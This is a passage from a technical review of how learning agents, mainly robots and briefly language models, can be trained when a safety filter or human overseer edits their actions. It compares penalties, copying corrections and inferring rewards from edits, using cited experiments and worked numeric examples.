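penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)²

With a weight *w* of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 for proposing 0.7 and 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08 for proposing 1.0. The robot still moves at 0.6 in both cases, but it now receives a slightly higher reward for the closer proposal, and the gradient points back towards the permitted speeds.

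Changing the reward doesn't fix the policy design, because its gradient still has to pass through the projection. A *per-sample loss* instead applies the same squared distance directly to the actor, bypassing both the critic and the projection. This loss brings a proposal of 1.0 down to the limit. At 0.6 the distance is zero, so the loss has no further effect. It also doesn't account for edits that the current action will cause later.

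Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a *penalty critic*, an extra network that receives the proposal and estimates the discounted total of all future penalties. Suppose that moving at 0.6 now will lead to an edit with a penalty of 0.08 on the next step, and that moving at 0.4 will not. The per-sample loss is zero for both speeds. With a discount factor of 0.9, an accurate penalty critic gives 0.072 for the faster speed and 0 for the slower one, so the actor learns to slow down before it reaches the limit.

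Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, object to abrupt edits in both designs and replace projection with blending, in which the overseer's share rises smoothly with the risk. If the safe action is 0.2 and the share is 0.5, a proposal of 0.7 runs at 0.45 and a proposal of 1.0 at 0.6, so the two have different results and the gradient is preserved. But blending also changes permitted proposals, and 0.6 would run at 0.4. As the overseer's share approaches 1, every proposal runs at nearly the same speed and aliasing returns.

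### Four simulated tasks

Markgraf and colleagues compared the designs on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a small robot around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each combination of task, algorithm and method seven times and tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

The table gives average returns for TD3, using the best of the four weights wherever there is a repair. Returns closer to zero are better.

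| Task | Environment design | With penalty | Policy design | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without repairs, the environment design was clearly better on every task except the pendulum. Several training runs with the policy design never converged to a working policy, which fits the theory that its gradient problem is more damaging.

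The repairs changed the ranking, and in statistical tests at least one repaired version of the policy design always matched or beat the penalised environment design. This comparison slightly favours the policy design, because it had two repairs to choose from and the environment design had one. Returns also varied widely, with standard deviations of around 20 on the obstacle task.

The policy design was also much slower to train. Differentiating through the projection multiplied training time by about 3.6 on the obstacle task, 6 on the pendulum and 12 on the other two. Markgraf and colleagues expect faster software to narrow the gap. Until then, the plain environment design is the sensible default, particularly where a good penalty weight is hard to find.

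With A2C, the two unrepaired designs had the same average returns to two decimal places on all four tasks, as the theory predicts.

### Training a quadrotor with its filter on

A designer could also train the agent with no filter and add one afterwards. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, compared this with having the filter on throughout. Their filter predicts where a command will lead over the next 20 steps and changes the command as little as possible to keep the flight within its limits. They trained policies to fly a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, in a figure of eight.

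They made three changes to ordinary training. The filter edited the agent's commands, the reward included a penalty on the squared size of each edit, and each practice flight started from a position the filter could keep safe. They used PPO, which learns from actions chosen by its current policy, so the training record had to hold the agent's proposed command along with the result of the edited one.

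In simulation, where a perfect flight would score 250, the agent trained with all three changes scored 214.1 under the filter. An agent trained without the filter and then flown under it scored 200.2 and gave much jerkier commands. With a penalty for breaking the limits added to its training, it scored up to 210.3. The agents differed more in safety during training. The agent with the filter broke a limit on 0.22% of training steps, and the agent without one did so on 82.8%.

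Filtering the commands and starting from safe positions also let agents reach 80% of their final score ten times sooner. However, each training step with all three changes took about five times as long because of the extra computation.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew a real Crazyflie with policies trained in simulation, five times per policy. The agent trained with the filter averaged 316.1 out of a possible 375, and the agent trained without it averaged 263.5. But another agent trained without the filter, and penalised for breaking the limits, averaged 311.7, so most of the improvement in flying didn't require the filter during training.

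There is also a practical reason why the record has to contain the proposal. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022), PPO agents trained to dock a simulated spacecraft while a filter took over near the safety limits. In one version of the task, agents docked in 85% of tests when their records held the proposal, and in none when their records held the filter's action instead.

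### When the editor leaves

The case for this view depends on the overseer staying. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested their simulated agents again with the filter switched off:

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
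| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The agent with the best score under the filter could barely fly without it. This is another example of action aliasing, since an agent with a small penalty can send wild commands and rely on the filter to turn them into good ones. A penalty weight of 10 lowered the score under the filter by only 3.4 points and preserved the average score when the filter was removed, though individual results varied widely. Every agent broke the safety limits without the filter, but those with larger penalties did so less often.

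Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to find out how common this dependence is. They concluded that it sometimes occurs, depending partly on the random numbers used in training. In a two-dimensional docking task, agents trained with one type of filter and no penalty succeeded in 92% of tests with the filter on and 34% with it off. With a penalty, the rates were 73% and 46%. In a three-dimensional version, penalised agents did about equally well either way, at 89% and 92%. Across the experiments, the agents that did best without a filter were generally those that trained without one and lost reward for each violation.

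Some designers plan from the start to remove the filter. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot in simulation with a filter and a reward for staying within the safety limits. The real robot then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles with no filter running. The safety reward is essential to the method because it trains the policy to propose safe actions itself. Successful demonstrations are weaker evidence than the guarantee the filter would have provided, but they show that a policy trained with a filter need not depend on it.

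### When the penalty is too large

A designer might make the penalty very large to prevent dependence, and in theory this would be harmless. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that an optimal agent never triggers the filter when edits carry a penalty. It can get any permitted action without a penalty by proposing that action itself, so the penalty doesn't change the best result it can achieve.

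An agent that is still learning has to try things, and some of its attempts will go over the limit. Suppose the reward equals the robot's speed, and the robot explores by proposing 0.1 above or 0.1 below the speed it is aiming for. With no penalty, it can aim for 0.7, and every proposal runs at the limit of 0.6. With a penalty weight of 20, its best aim is just above 0.5, which leaves a margin for its own errors but lowers its average speed to about 0.51.

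In the tests by Markgraf and colleagues, A2C's average return on the pendulum was −177 with no penalty, −25 with a weight of 0.5 and −156 with a weight of 2. TD3 in the environment design hardly ever triggered the pendulum's filter even without a penalty, so there was almost nothing for a penalty to correct, and a weight of 2 lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. A weight can't safely be copied from one system to another, because its effect depends on the units of the action and the size of the other rewards.

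Large penalties do the most damage when the best action lies on the boundary of what the filter permits. In the obstacle task, something always stands between the robot and its goal, so the shortest safe route runs close past it. Every penalty weight lowered A2C's return in the environment design, from −19.5 with no penalty to −56.1 with a weight of 2. The number of edits per episode rose from 57 to 100. Markgraf and colleagues don't explain the increase. One possible reason is that squaring keeps the penalty for small edits low, so sixteen edits of 0.1 incur the same total penalty as one of 0.4.

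The per-sample loss did best on this task with TD3 because it stops pushing once the proposal reaches the boundary, where the best action was. This behaviour is also the loss's main weakness. A modest penalty can work at a boundary too. A simulated quadrotor was given a figure of eight slightly larger than the space it could fly in, so it had to follow the limits at the edges, and a penalty weight of 1 gave the best score.

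If a human overseer is present on only some routes, penalizing edits can also teach the agent to avoid those routes. Suppose the rival route in the junction example has no overseer and is worth 3 instead of 5. An agent that takes edits into account goes to the junction, which is worth 3.6. If each edit costs it 1, the junction is worth only 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 2.7, so it takes the rival route. It would do better to go to the junction and propose the action worth 4 itself, but it can't learn that if it has stopped going there.

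## The view that the edited action is the right answer

The third view is that the agent should learn to copy the edited action, because an overseer's edit shows what the agent should have done. Training that ignores edits discards this information, and training that treats the editor as part of the environment uses it only indirectly, through the reward. If a robot proposes a speed of 1.0 and an edit reduces it to 0.6, the training example pairs the situation with 0.6.

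A reward is a much weaker hint than a correction, which specifies an action for a particular step. A reward measures how well an action went but doesn't identify a better one, so the agent has to find one by trial and error. Many robot tasks also give only one reward, for success or failure, after several minutes' work.

Corrections also concentrate on the agent's own mistakes, whereas a new demonstration mostly covers things the agent can already do. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), robots trained on corrections of their own failures did better overall on seven tasks than robots trained on additional full demonstrations. This advantage shrinks if the person keeps control after the robot has recovered, because the correction then makes up a smaller share of the training data.

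### From DAgger to human-gated DAgger

The simplest way to learn by copying is behavioural cloning, in which an expert performs the task and the policy learns to predict the expert's action in each situation. Its weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the agent into a situation the expert never encountered, so it has no example to follow and makes a larger mistake.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and the learner trains on all the examples collected so far. The training data therefore includes examples of how to recover from the learner's own mistakes. The paper tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

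DAgger is awkward for human experts because each step randomly runs either the expert's action or the learner's, with the learner's becoming more likely as training proceeds. When a person turns the steering wheel, the car may not respond, which feels like a delay in the controls and can change how the person steers.

In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a person takes over when they judge the situation unsafe, keeps exclusive control until it is safe again, and then hands control back. The method adds only the actions from those stretches to its training data. In a driving task, each method started with 10,000 examples from behavioural cloning and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became erratic in the later rounds, when the learner had most of the control.

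Kelly and colleagues also warn against using shared control to collect examples, because pilots who know that a system is altering their inputs often respond more strongly than they otherwise would. Human-gated DAgger avoids this problem by having the human take full control, so its success is not evidence that copying partial edits would work as well.

### The advantage label in π∗0.6

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence combined copying with reinforcement learning in π∗0.6, a large vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (*π∗0.6*, 2025) trained it on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and attempts in which an expert operator took over to correct a mistake.

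The training method has to distinguish good actions from bad ones in this mixture. It uses a second network, the value function, which predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds. The number counts as negative, so a higher value means less work left, and failure gets a very low value. The *advantage* of an action is how much better things turned out than the value function had predicted:

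advantage = reward over the next steps + value afterwards − value before

Each step has a reward of −1. Suppose the value function predicts that finishing a shirt will take 100 more steps. If the robot takes 20 steps and the prediction falls to 70, the advantage is −20 − 70 + 100 = 10. If the prediction falls only to 90, the advantage is −10, because the robot took 20 steps to make 10 steps' progress.

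The method turns this number into a text label in the model's input, which is "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model then learns to reproduce every action in the data, good or bad, given its label. When the robot is at work, its input contains the positive label, which prompts the model to produce the kind of action that had that label in training. Failed attempts remain useful because they teach the model which actions go with the negative label.

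Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function would have given them. Amin and colleagues found this useful, and they justify it by assuming that experts always provide good corrections. The rule matters when a correction looks slow. If an operator spends 20 steps backing the arm out of a tangle and the predicted number of remaining steps only falls from 100 to 95, the advantage is −15. Without the forced label, the model would learn this rescue as a bad example.

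The rest of a corrected episode also goes into the training data, but the robot's own actions keep the label the value function gives them. An episode can therefore contain a stretch labeled negative, in which the robot crumples the shirt, followed by one labeled positive, in which the operator straightens it.

This division of credit is imperfect because the value function learns from how each episode ended. If a rescued attempt counts as a success, the value function may assign a higher value to the robot's steps before the rescue than it would have if the robot had been left to fail.

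On two of the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate compared with the same model trained on demonstrations for the task. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

How much the corrections contributed is less clear. The robot's successes per hour at folding T-shirts and shorts rose by 50% over two rounds of training without any corrections. It also learned, from its own practice alone, to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up in 97% of attempts. Training for box assembly included corrections in 360 of the 960 attempts in each round, and successes per hour fell after the first round and doubled after the second. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the forced positive label.

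Amin and colleagues caution that corrections alone are unlikely to fix everything. Taking over disrupts the robot, even experts correct inconsistently, and corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as overall speed. The corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would struggle to find, while the remaining improvement comes from reinforcement learning.

### How good human corrections are

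In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that people correct well. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and corrected about 40,000 steps. The researchers scored the corrections with a value function from a separately trained policy. The corrections scored worse than both that policy's actions and human demonstrations of the same tasks.

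The participants also tended to step in after progress had stalled, rather than in response to a single bad action. This weakens the claim that a correction shows what to do in the exact situation where the agent erred, because often it shows how to recover from the error instead.

Often the person and the robot had different methods. Both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, but one might grasp an object from the left and the other from the right. A robot that copies the person's grasp in some situations and keeps its own in others can end up with an unhelpful mixture of the two.

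Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a suggestion worth exploring. Their method adds a bonus to the reward for each corrected step and uses a small amount of direct copying. The bonus creates its own credit problem, because ordinary reinforcement learning passes rewards back to earlier steps. With a bonus of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the step before the correction would gain 0.9, and the robot would learn to get into situations that need correction.

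To solve this, they train two critics. The first learns only from the task's reward and supplies all estimates of future reward. The second, which the policy learns from, adds the current step's bonus to those estimates. The bonus therefore applies only to the corrected step. They report success rates 10% to 50% higher than those of competing methods.

Experiments on real robots also suggest that copying corrections helps, but only up to a point. *ConRFT* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared copying human corrections, using human-gated DAgger, with reinforcement learning that also used them. The eight tasks included opening a drawer and fitting a wheel to a chair. Both methods started from models that succeeded 39.4% of the time on average. Copying corrections raised this to 65%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 96.3%.

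The reinforcement learning method still included copying in its objective, so the result supports adding rewards to corrections, not discarding the corrections. Chen and colleagues attribute copying's weaker result to inconsistent corrections, such as different angles of insertion. On one task, hanging a decorative knot, copying lowered the success rate from 55% to 50%, but that is a difference of one success in 20 trials.

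Copying also limits speed. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to plug in an Ethernet cable. The version that copied corrections succeeded about as often as the version that used reinforcement learning, but was slower because it could only learn to move as fast as the people it copied. In half its attempts, the reinforcement learning version was faster than every human demonstration.

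A copied correction may also say little about other situations. *OopsieRecover* (2026) points out that this kind of training generalises only if there are enough corrections in similar situations, because a movement alone doesn't show which feature of the scene mattered to the person. (Comparing the action before and after the edit can reveal more about what the person wants, but that is a different use of the record from copying.)

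### When the example contains the agent's own action

In these experiments, people corrected the agent by taking over and choosing the whole action. A partial edit keeps part of what the agent chose, so training on the edited action also trains the agent to repeat that part.

In the speed example, a weight of 0.3 blended the robot's 1.0 and the overseer's 0.2 into 0.76, so 0.76 goes into the training data. The overseer never wanted that speed. If the robot learns to copy it exactly, its next proposal is 0.76, the next blend is 0.7 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.592, and so on. The gap between the robot's speed and the overseer's choice shrinks from 0.8 to 0.56 and then to 0.39. In general,

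gap after n rounds = 0.8 × (1 − α)ⁿ

A takeover would bring the robot to the overseer's choice in one round. With α = 0.3, the robot takes eight rounds to get within 0.05 of that choice, and the overseer has to correct it every time. An overseer who steps in only above a limit of 0.6 would stop correcting after the second round, with the robot at 0.592. That is fine if the overseer only cares about the limit, but not if 0.2 was the right speed.

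Projection has a similar problem when the action has several parts. If a filter caps the speed but doesn't change the heading, the training example contains the robot's original heading. A rule that labels every edited action "positive" would label that heading positive too, although the filter never assessed it.

When the edit is a blend, simple arithmetic recovers the overseer's choice, provided the system has recorded the proposal and the weight:

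e = a + (a' − a)/α = 1.0 + (0.76 − 1.0)/0.3 = 0.2

But dividing by a small weight magnifies errors. If a sensor records the executed speed as 0.73 instead of 0.76, the formula gives 0.1. The result may also be misleading when the overseer is a person. Someone who feels the robot resisting may push harder than they would in full control, as the pilots did, and the formula then returns the exaggerated push. When a person's hand is on the robot, there may not even be a fixed weight to record.

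### Removing one user's corrections

If several people correct the same robot, each person's recorded edits also contain what the others have taught it. This matters when an operator has to remove one person's influence, for example because that person withdraws consent or gave wrong corrections. It is one reason Pathak and Krishna found a user's influence harder to undo after nudges than after takeovers.

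The experiments used two simulated tasks. In one, a robot carries an object through a low or a high gap in a wall and puts it down in a goal area. In the other, a three-jointed arm lifts an object over a block and places it on a shelf. Three scripted users were programmed with different preferences for where to put the object, how fast to move, and which gap to use in the first task or which way the elbow should point in the second.

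The robot first learned from 200 demonstrations. Each user then had four sessions of ten attempts, and after each session the policy was trained to copy the recorded corrections. Half of each training batch came from the latest session, a quarter from earlier corrections and a quarter from the original demonstrations. When takeover users disliked what the robot was doing, they drove it themselves until the attempt ended. Nudging users instead blended their choice with the robot's from that point on, usually with α = 0.3.

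Pathak and Krishna measured how far each removal method ended up from the target, the robot that would have existed without the removed user. Their unit is the noise floor, the average distance between runs that differ only in their random seeds. A distance of 1 is about as close as a removal method can be expected to get.

The best method was replay, which restores the policy from before the user's first session and repeats everyone else's training sessions in their original order. With takeovers, replay ended 0.91 noise floors from the target in the delivery task and 0.90 in the arm task. With nudges, the distances were 1.50 and 1.69. Most experiments used 20 random seeds.

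Order mattered even for takeovers. In the delivery task, deleting the user's data and retraining on the rest in one pass ended 1.30 noise floors from the target, because one-pass retraining loses the order in which the robot learned. Pathak and Krishna also ran a control in which every user corrected the original robot, so that nobody's corrections depended on anyone else's. The distance was still 1.30, so dependence between users wasn't the cause. Replaying the sessions in a shuffled order also moved the result away from the target.

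With nudges, the dependence between users does matter. Pathak and Krishna tried seven correction strengths (α) in the delivery task. Replay left the robot farther from the target than chance would explain when α was between 0.2 and 0.6, but not when it was 0.1 or at least 0.8. At most of the strengths where replay failed, the robot also kept more of the removed user's habits than it should have.

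One repair is to rebuild each recorded correction as if the removed user had never taken part. Suppose the robot proposed 1.0, another user who prefers 0.2 nudged it to 0.76, and the robot would have proposed 0.8 without the removed user. The correct example would then be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. An operator who has only the log can apply the recorded nudge of −0.24 to the new proposal, which gives 0.56. This overshoots, because that user would have nudged a slower robot less.

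In the experiments, this kind of relabelling did worse than plain replay at every correction strength. The overshoot can't be the whole explanation, because in the example 0.56 is closer to 0.62 than the recorded 0.76 is. Perhaps the errors build up, since each rebuilt example depends on a policy shaped by earlier rebuilt examples.

Pathak and Krishna also tested an ideal version that used each user's true preferred action. For values of α up to 0.3, it removed 43% to 64% of the error in the robot's habits, but it hardly changed the overall distance between the robot's actions and the target's. The removed user had also changed which situations the robot got into, and so which situations the other users corrected. Relabelling cannot supply the corrections those users would have made in other situations.

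They say a real operator can't use this ideal version because the operator doesn't know what each user would have preferred. But a system that sets the blending weight itself could log the weight, and the formula in the previous section would then give the user's choice. That would make the ideal version possible, though its benefits would still be limited.

An operator could also keep training without the removed user. In one test, that user had taught the delivery robot to prefer one gap, and all the remaining users preferred the other. After eight more rounds, 15% of the habit remained because training reused stored data that still included the old corrections. Deleting them reduced this to 2%. With nudges, the habit was weaker to begin with and faded within two rounds, so a weak edit does less damage when it is wrong.

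These effects are fairly small. Even before any removal, the robots were only 1.0 to 1.75 noise floors from the target.

### Keeping the proposal and the edit apart

Some systems make these problems worse by overwriting the agent's proposal. In *RL Token*, a small network takes a large model's proposed movement as input and refines it, and training penalises the small network for straying far from the proposal. When a person intervenes, the system stores the person's action in place of the proposal. The small network therefore trains partly on human actions recorded as proposals, but when the robot works alone, every proposal comes from the large model.

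Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, keep both. They train a separate network to predict how a person would change a given proposal, and how much that change varies, for each part of the action. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy while keeping it close to the predicted correction, using a squared distance that divides by the variance:

distance = average over the parts of (policy's action − predicted correction)² / variance

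On a phone-charging task, corrections to the least consistent joint varied about three times as much as corrections to the most consistent one. Their variance was therefore about nine times as large, so the same deviation from the person's choice counts about nine times as much on the most consistent joint. The robot copies people closely where their corrections are consistent and has more freedom elsewhere.

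With the same amount of training data, this method succeeded in an average of 91.2% of trials across four tasks, compared with 57.5% for the *RL Token* method. The two systems differ in several ways, but Zhao and colleagues also tested their own with individual components removed. On the task of hanging up a packet of snacks, predicting corrections without access to the proposal worked worse than not predicting them. Without the proposal, the network can't distinguish a large correction made because the person wanted something unusual from one made because of an unusual proposal.

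The same logic applies to partial edits. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) distinguishes two ways to use a correction. The policy can learn to produce the corrected action, or a second network can learn the difference between the proposal and the correction. In the speed example, the second network would learn −0.24. If the original policy stays fixed, adding this to its proposal gives 0.76, so the method still produces the blend rather than the overseer's 0.2. The advantage is a record of which part came from whom.

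A test on a real robot suggests that partial corrections can still make very good training data. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) fitted a handle to a robot arm so that a person could push the arm while its policy kept running. The person could feel which way the policy was driving the arm and push only as hard as necessary. The system recorded the robot's command and the person's change separately, and a small added network learned the change.

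After 50 corrected episodes, the robot's success rate rose from 40% to 100% at standing books up on a shelf, and from 20% to 70% at fitting a belt onto two pulleys. When the same kind of network learned from takeovers, the rates were 45 and 30 points lower. Takeovers caused a sudden jump when control switched, and the resulting policies sometimes made large, erratic movements. Each task had only 20 trials, but the differences are large.

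This result qualifies the warning by Kelly and colleagues that shared control spoils the examples. They worried that people can't feel what their input is doing, but the handle lets people feel it. The person also decides how far the robot moves, whereas a fixed α of 0.3 gives them only 30% of what they ask for.

The method can fail when training continues over several rounds. In a variant of the book task, the additional network learned from 20 episodes and then updated after every ten more. The person had to push harder as the rounds went on, and the final policy failed every time. Training once on all 50 episodes worked much better. The robot did best when training gave extra weight to the moments just after a correction began. Giving extra weight to the moments just before the correction too lowered the success rate, because those moments mostly show the robot going wrong.

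A log that supports all these uses has to contain the agent's proposal, the edit and the identity of the editor as separate entries. It should also record the blending weight, if there is one, and the order and random seeds of the training updates, which replay needs. Such a log has limits as a way of tracing who taught the robot what. In Pathak and Krishna's tests with one clearly harmful user among three, replay identified that user in 85% to 95% of runs. With six users whose preferences were random, its ranking of their influence was no better than a simple count of their corrections. (The log is also a privacy risk. The log and every copy of the policy saved after a user's first session contain traces of that user, so honouring a removal request means deleting the log and those copies once the replay is done.)

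### Tokens written by an editor

For a language model, an action is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model writes a tool call that pays Ada 20, and a reviewer changes the amount to 12. Each token in the edited call comes from either the model or the reviewer, not a blend of the two, and the tokens that the reviewer left alone are still the model's own choice.

A developer who trains on the edited call has to decide how much each token should count. The usual measure of error for copying text, with a weight *w* for each token, is

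loss = − sum over tokens of w × log(probability the model gives the token)

Copying the whole call means setting every weight to 1. If the model gave "12" a probability of 1% and "Ada" 90%, they contribute about 4.6 and 0.1 to the loss, so training concentrates on the reviewer's change. Training also makes the model slightly more confident about "Ada", even if the reviewer never checked the name.

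Masking sets the weight of the reviewer's tokens to 0 in the training loss. The model still reads "12" as context for later tokens, but it doesn't learn to write it. Developers often mask users' messages too. Masking suits people who think training should ignore edits, but it removes the training on edits that supporters of the copying view want.

Reweighting gives the reviewer's tokens some other weight. In reinforcement learning, one standard choice is the probability that the model would have written the token divided by the probability that its actual author would have. If the model had a 0.01 probability of writing "12" and the reviewer was certain to write it, the weight is 0.01/1 = 0.01. This ratio corrects for the data having come from someone other than the model, but here it has nearly the same effect as masking. It gives the least weight to the tokens the model was least likely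 to write, which are the ones that copying is most meant to teach. The robot experiments don't settle which of these weights works best for text.

The edited tokens affect what the model writes afterwards, whatever weight they get in training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a system that corrects a language model's false statements, and distinguishes corrections inserted into the text while the model is still writing from corrections kept out of it. An inserted correction influences the rest of the answer because the model reads it and continues from it. Masking the editor's words therefore doesn't remove the editor's influence from the training data. If the model gets full credit for a good ending, some of that credit belongs to the editor.

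## The view that an edit is evidence of what the overseer wants

Copying an edited action assumes that the edited action was right. A weaker assumption is that the overseer preferred it to the one the agent proposed. If an overseer cuts a robot's speed from 1.0 to 0.6, the robot can learn that 0.6 is better than 1.0 without learning that 0.6 is best.

Shivaswamy and Joachims built a theory on this assumption in *Coactive Learning*. In their model, the user corrects a system by giving it a result that is slightly better, but not necessarily the best. They argued that ordinary behaviour, such as clicking on search results, supplies many such improvements.

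The weaker assumption, that an edit is better than the action it replaced, fits how people work. Someone fixing a draft email usually stops when it is good enough, and a supervisor who pulls a robot arm away from a hot pan isn't choosing the ideal path. The forced positive labels in π∗0.6 rely on the stronger assumption that the expert's action is good.

Learning what the overseer wants can also help in situations that nobody has corrected. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give the example of a person who pushes a robot closer to a table. A robot that learns a reward from the push will also move closer to a second table. Most robots that work around people instead treat a push as a disturbance, yielding to it and then returning to their original plan when the person lets go.

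### From an edit to a reward

Losey and colleagues assume that the person has a reward function in mind:

reward = θ₁ × feature₁ + θ₂ × feature₂ + … − λ × (effort of correcting)²

A feature is something measurable, such as a mug's tilt or its height above the table. The weights θ set how much each feature matters, and only the person knows them. The last term, with a positive constant λ, reflects that people would rather not have to push.

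For the speed example, leave effort out at first and suppose that

reward = speed − w × speed²

where the first term stands for progress, the second for danger, and *w* is the unknown weight on danger. Take two candidates. A relaxed overseer has w = 1 and likes a speed of 0.5 best. A cautious overseer has w = 2 and likes 0.25 best. Before any edit, the robot gives each candidate a probability of 50%.

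The robot also needs a model of how people choose. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / sum over all options of exp(β × reward of the option)

People choose at random when β = 0 and nearly always choose the best option when β is very large. The numbers below use β = 5. After the edit, the robot multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that such an overseer would have made that edit, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

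Treating an edit as a choice requires an assumption about which options the overseer had. The overseer could have chosen between leaving the speed at 1.0 and changing it to 0.6, or among all possible corrections, represented here by 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2.

| | Relaxed (w = 1) | Cautious (w = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward at 1.0 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward at 0.6 | 0.24 | −0.12 |
| Reward at 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
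| Chance of choosing 0.6 over 1.0 | 77% | 99% |
| Chance of choosing 0.6 from all three | 51% | 23% |

With two options, the edit makes the cautious candidate more likely, at 56%, because a cautious overseer would almost never let 1.0 through. But with three options, the same edit makes the relaxed candidate more likely, at 69%, because a cautious overseer would probably have lowered it to 0.2. Jeon and colleagues warn that the designer may guess the options wrongly, since nobody observes which ones a person had in mind.

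Effort can reverse the conclusion again. If λ = 1 and effort is the square of the change in speed, cutting the speed to 0.2 takes 0.64 units of effort and cutting it to 0.6 takes only 0.16. The chance of choosing 0.6 from all three options is then 58% for the relaxed overseer and 75% for the cautious one, so the cautious candidate is again more likely, at 57%. A small edit may mean that the overseer is nearly satisfied, or that they didn't want to put in the effort of a larger one.

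More edits help tell the relaxed overseer from the cautious one. Suppose the robot next proposes 0.6, and the overseer can leave it or cut it to 0.2. The relaxed overseer would cut it 23% of the time and the cautious one 60%.

A robot arm has too many possible movements for this calculation to run in full while someone is pushing it. Losey and colleagues therefore adjust the weights slightly after each push. In their simulations, this worked about as well as a more complete offline solution. In a user study with a seven-joint arm, participants preferred the robot that learned from their pushes.

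People who push such an arm also change things they didn't mean to. Lowering a mug may tilt it, and the robot may learn that the person wants it tilted. To limit this, Losey and colleagues had the robot update only the feature that best matched the correction.

A person's choice of correction carries no information about whether the robot's goal was right if every available correction reaches that goal. This happens in the model that Jeon and colleagues describe, where a push bends the robot's path near the point of contact and leaves both ends in place.

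### How much better an edit has to be

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, measure an edit's quality by the share *q* of the possible improvement that it achieves:

reward of the edit − reward of the proposal ≥ q × (best possible reward − reward of the proposal)

The best possible reward for the cautious overseer is 0.125. Cutting the speed from 1.0 to 0.6 raises the reward from −1 to −0.12, which is 78% of the possible gain, even though 0.6 is still more than twice the best speed.

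Some edits fall short of this share or make things worse, so the theory adds a noise term for the shortfall. It then gives a limit on how far the learner's choices fall below the best ones:

average shortfall ≤ (average noise + average ranking error) / q

The ranking error is the reward at stake when the learner scores its own proposal above the edit. Halving *q* doubles the limit on the shortfall, so weak edits slow learning but don't prevent it. Noise does more lasting damage because the guarantee allows a shortfall even if the learner ranks everything correctly. With an average noise of 0.1 and *q* = 0.5, that shortfall can be up to 0.2.

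Tucker and colleagues tested the idea on three text tasks with models of 124 million to 13 billion parameters. On all three, models learned faster from improved versions, even weak and noisy ones, than from the standard method, in which a person compares two of the model's own outputs. A likely reason is that the person supplies the better alternative, so the model doesn't have to find it by chance.

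### When the overseer steps in

The calculations so far use only the direction and size of an edit. A full record also shows when the overseer stepped in and what the agent had been doing until then.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested whether the timing of a correction adds information about the goal. In the study, 120 people each spent an hour supervising a robot arm as it fitted blocks into matching holes. The robot sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and people could grab the arm at any time to correct it. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed fixed plans. The sessions produced 3,585 corrections.

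The method first trains a network to predict when people step in, given the robot's movement and a possible goal. It then works backwards, so that a goal becomes more probable if it would have made an intervention at that moment likely. A second estimate uses the place where the person grips the arm and the speed and direction of their first push. The combined estimate weights the two:

P(goal) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(grip and push | goal)^0.2

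For corrections that began in the first 90% of the robot's movement, combining timing with grip and push located the goal more accurately than either estimate alone. When the researchers included later corrections, the combination did worse than grip and push alone. Timing also didn't improve on an estimate based on where the person let go of the arm, because people usually let go very close to the goal. Timing is therefore mainly useful for a robot that has to respond before the correction is finished.

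Earlier work by the same group also found that people step in earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seems more competent, so an early correction is not a reliable sign of a bad mistake.

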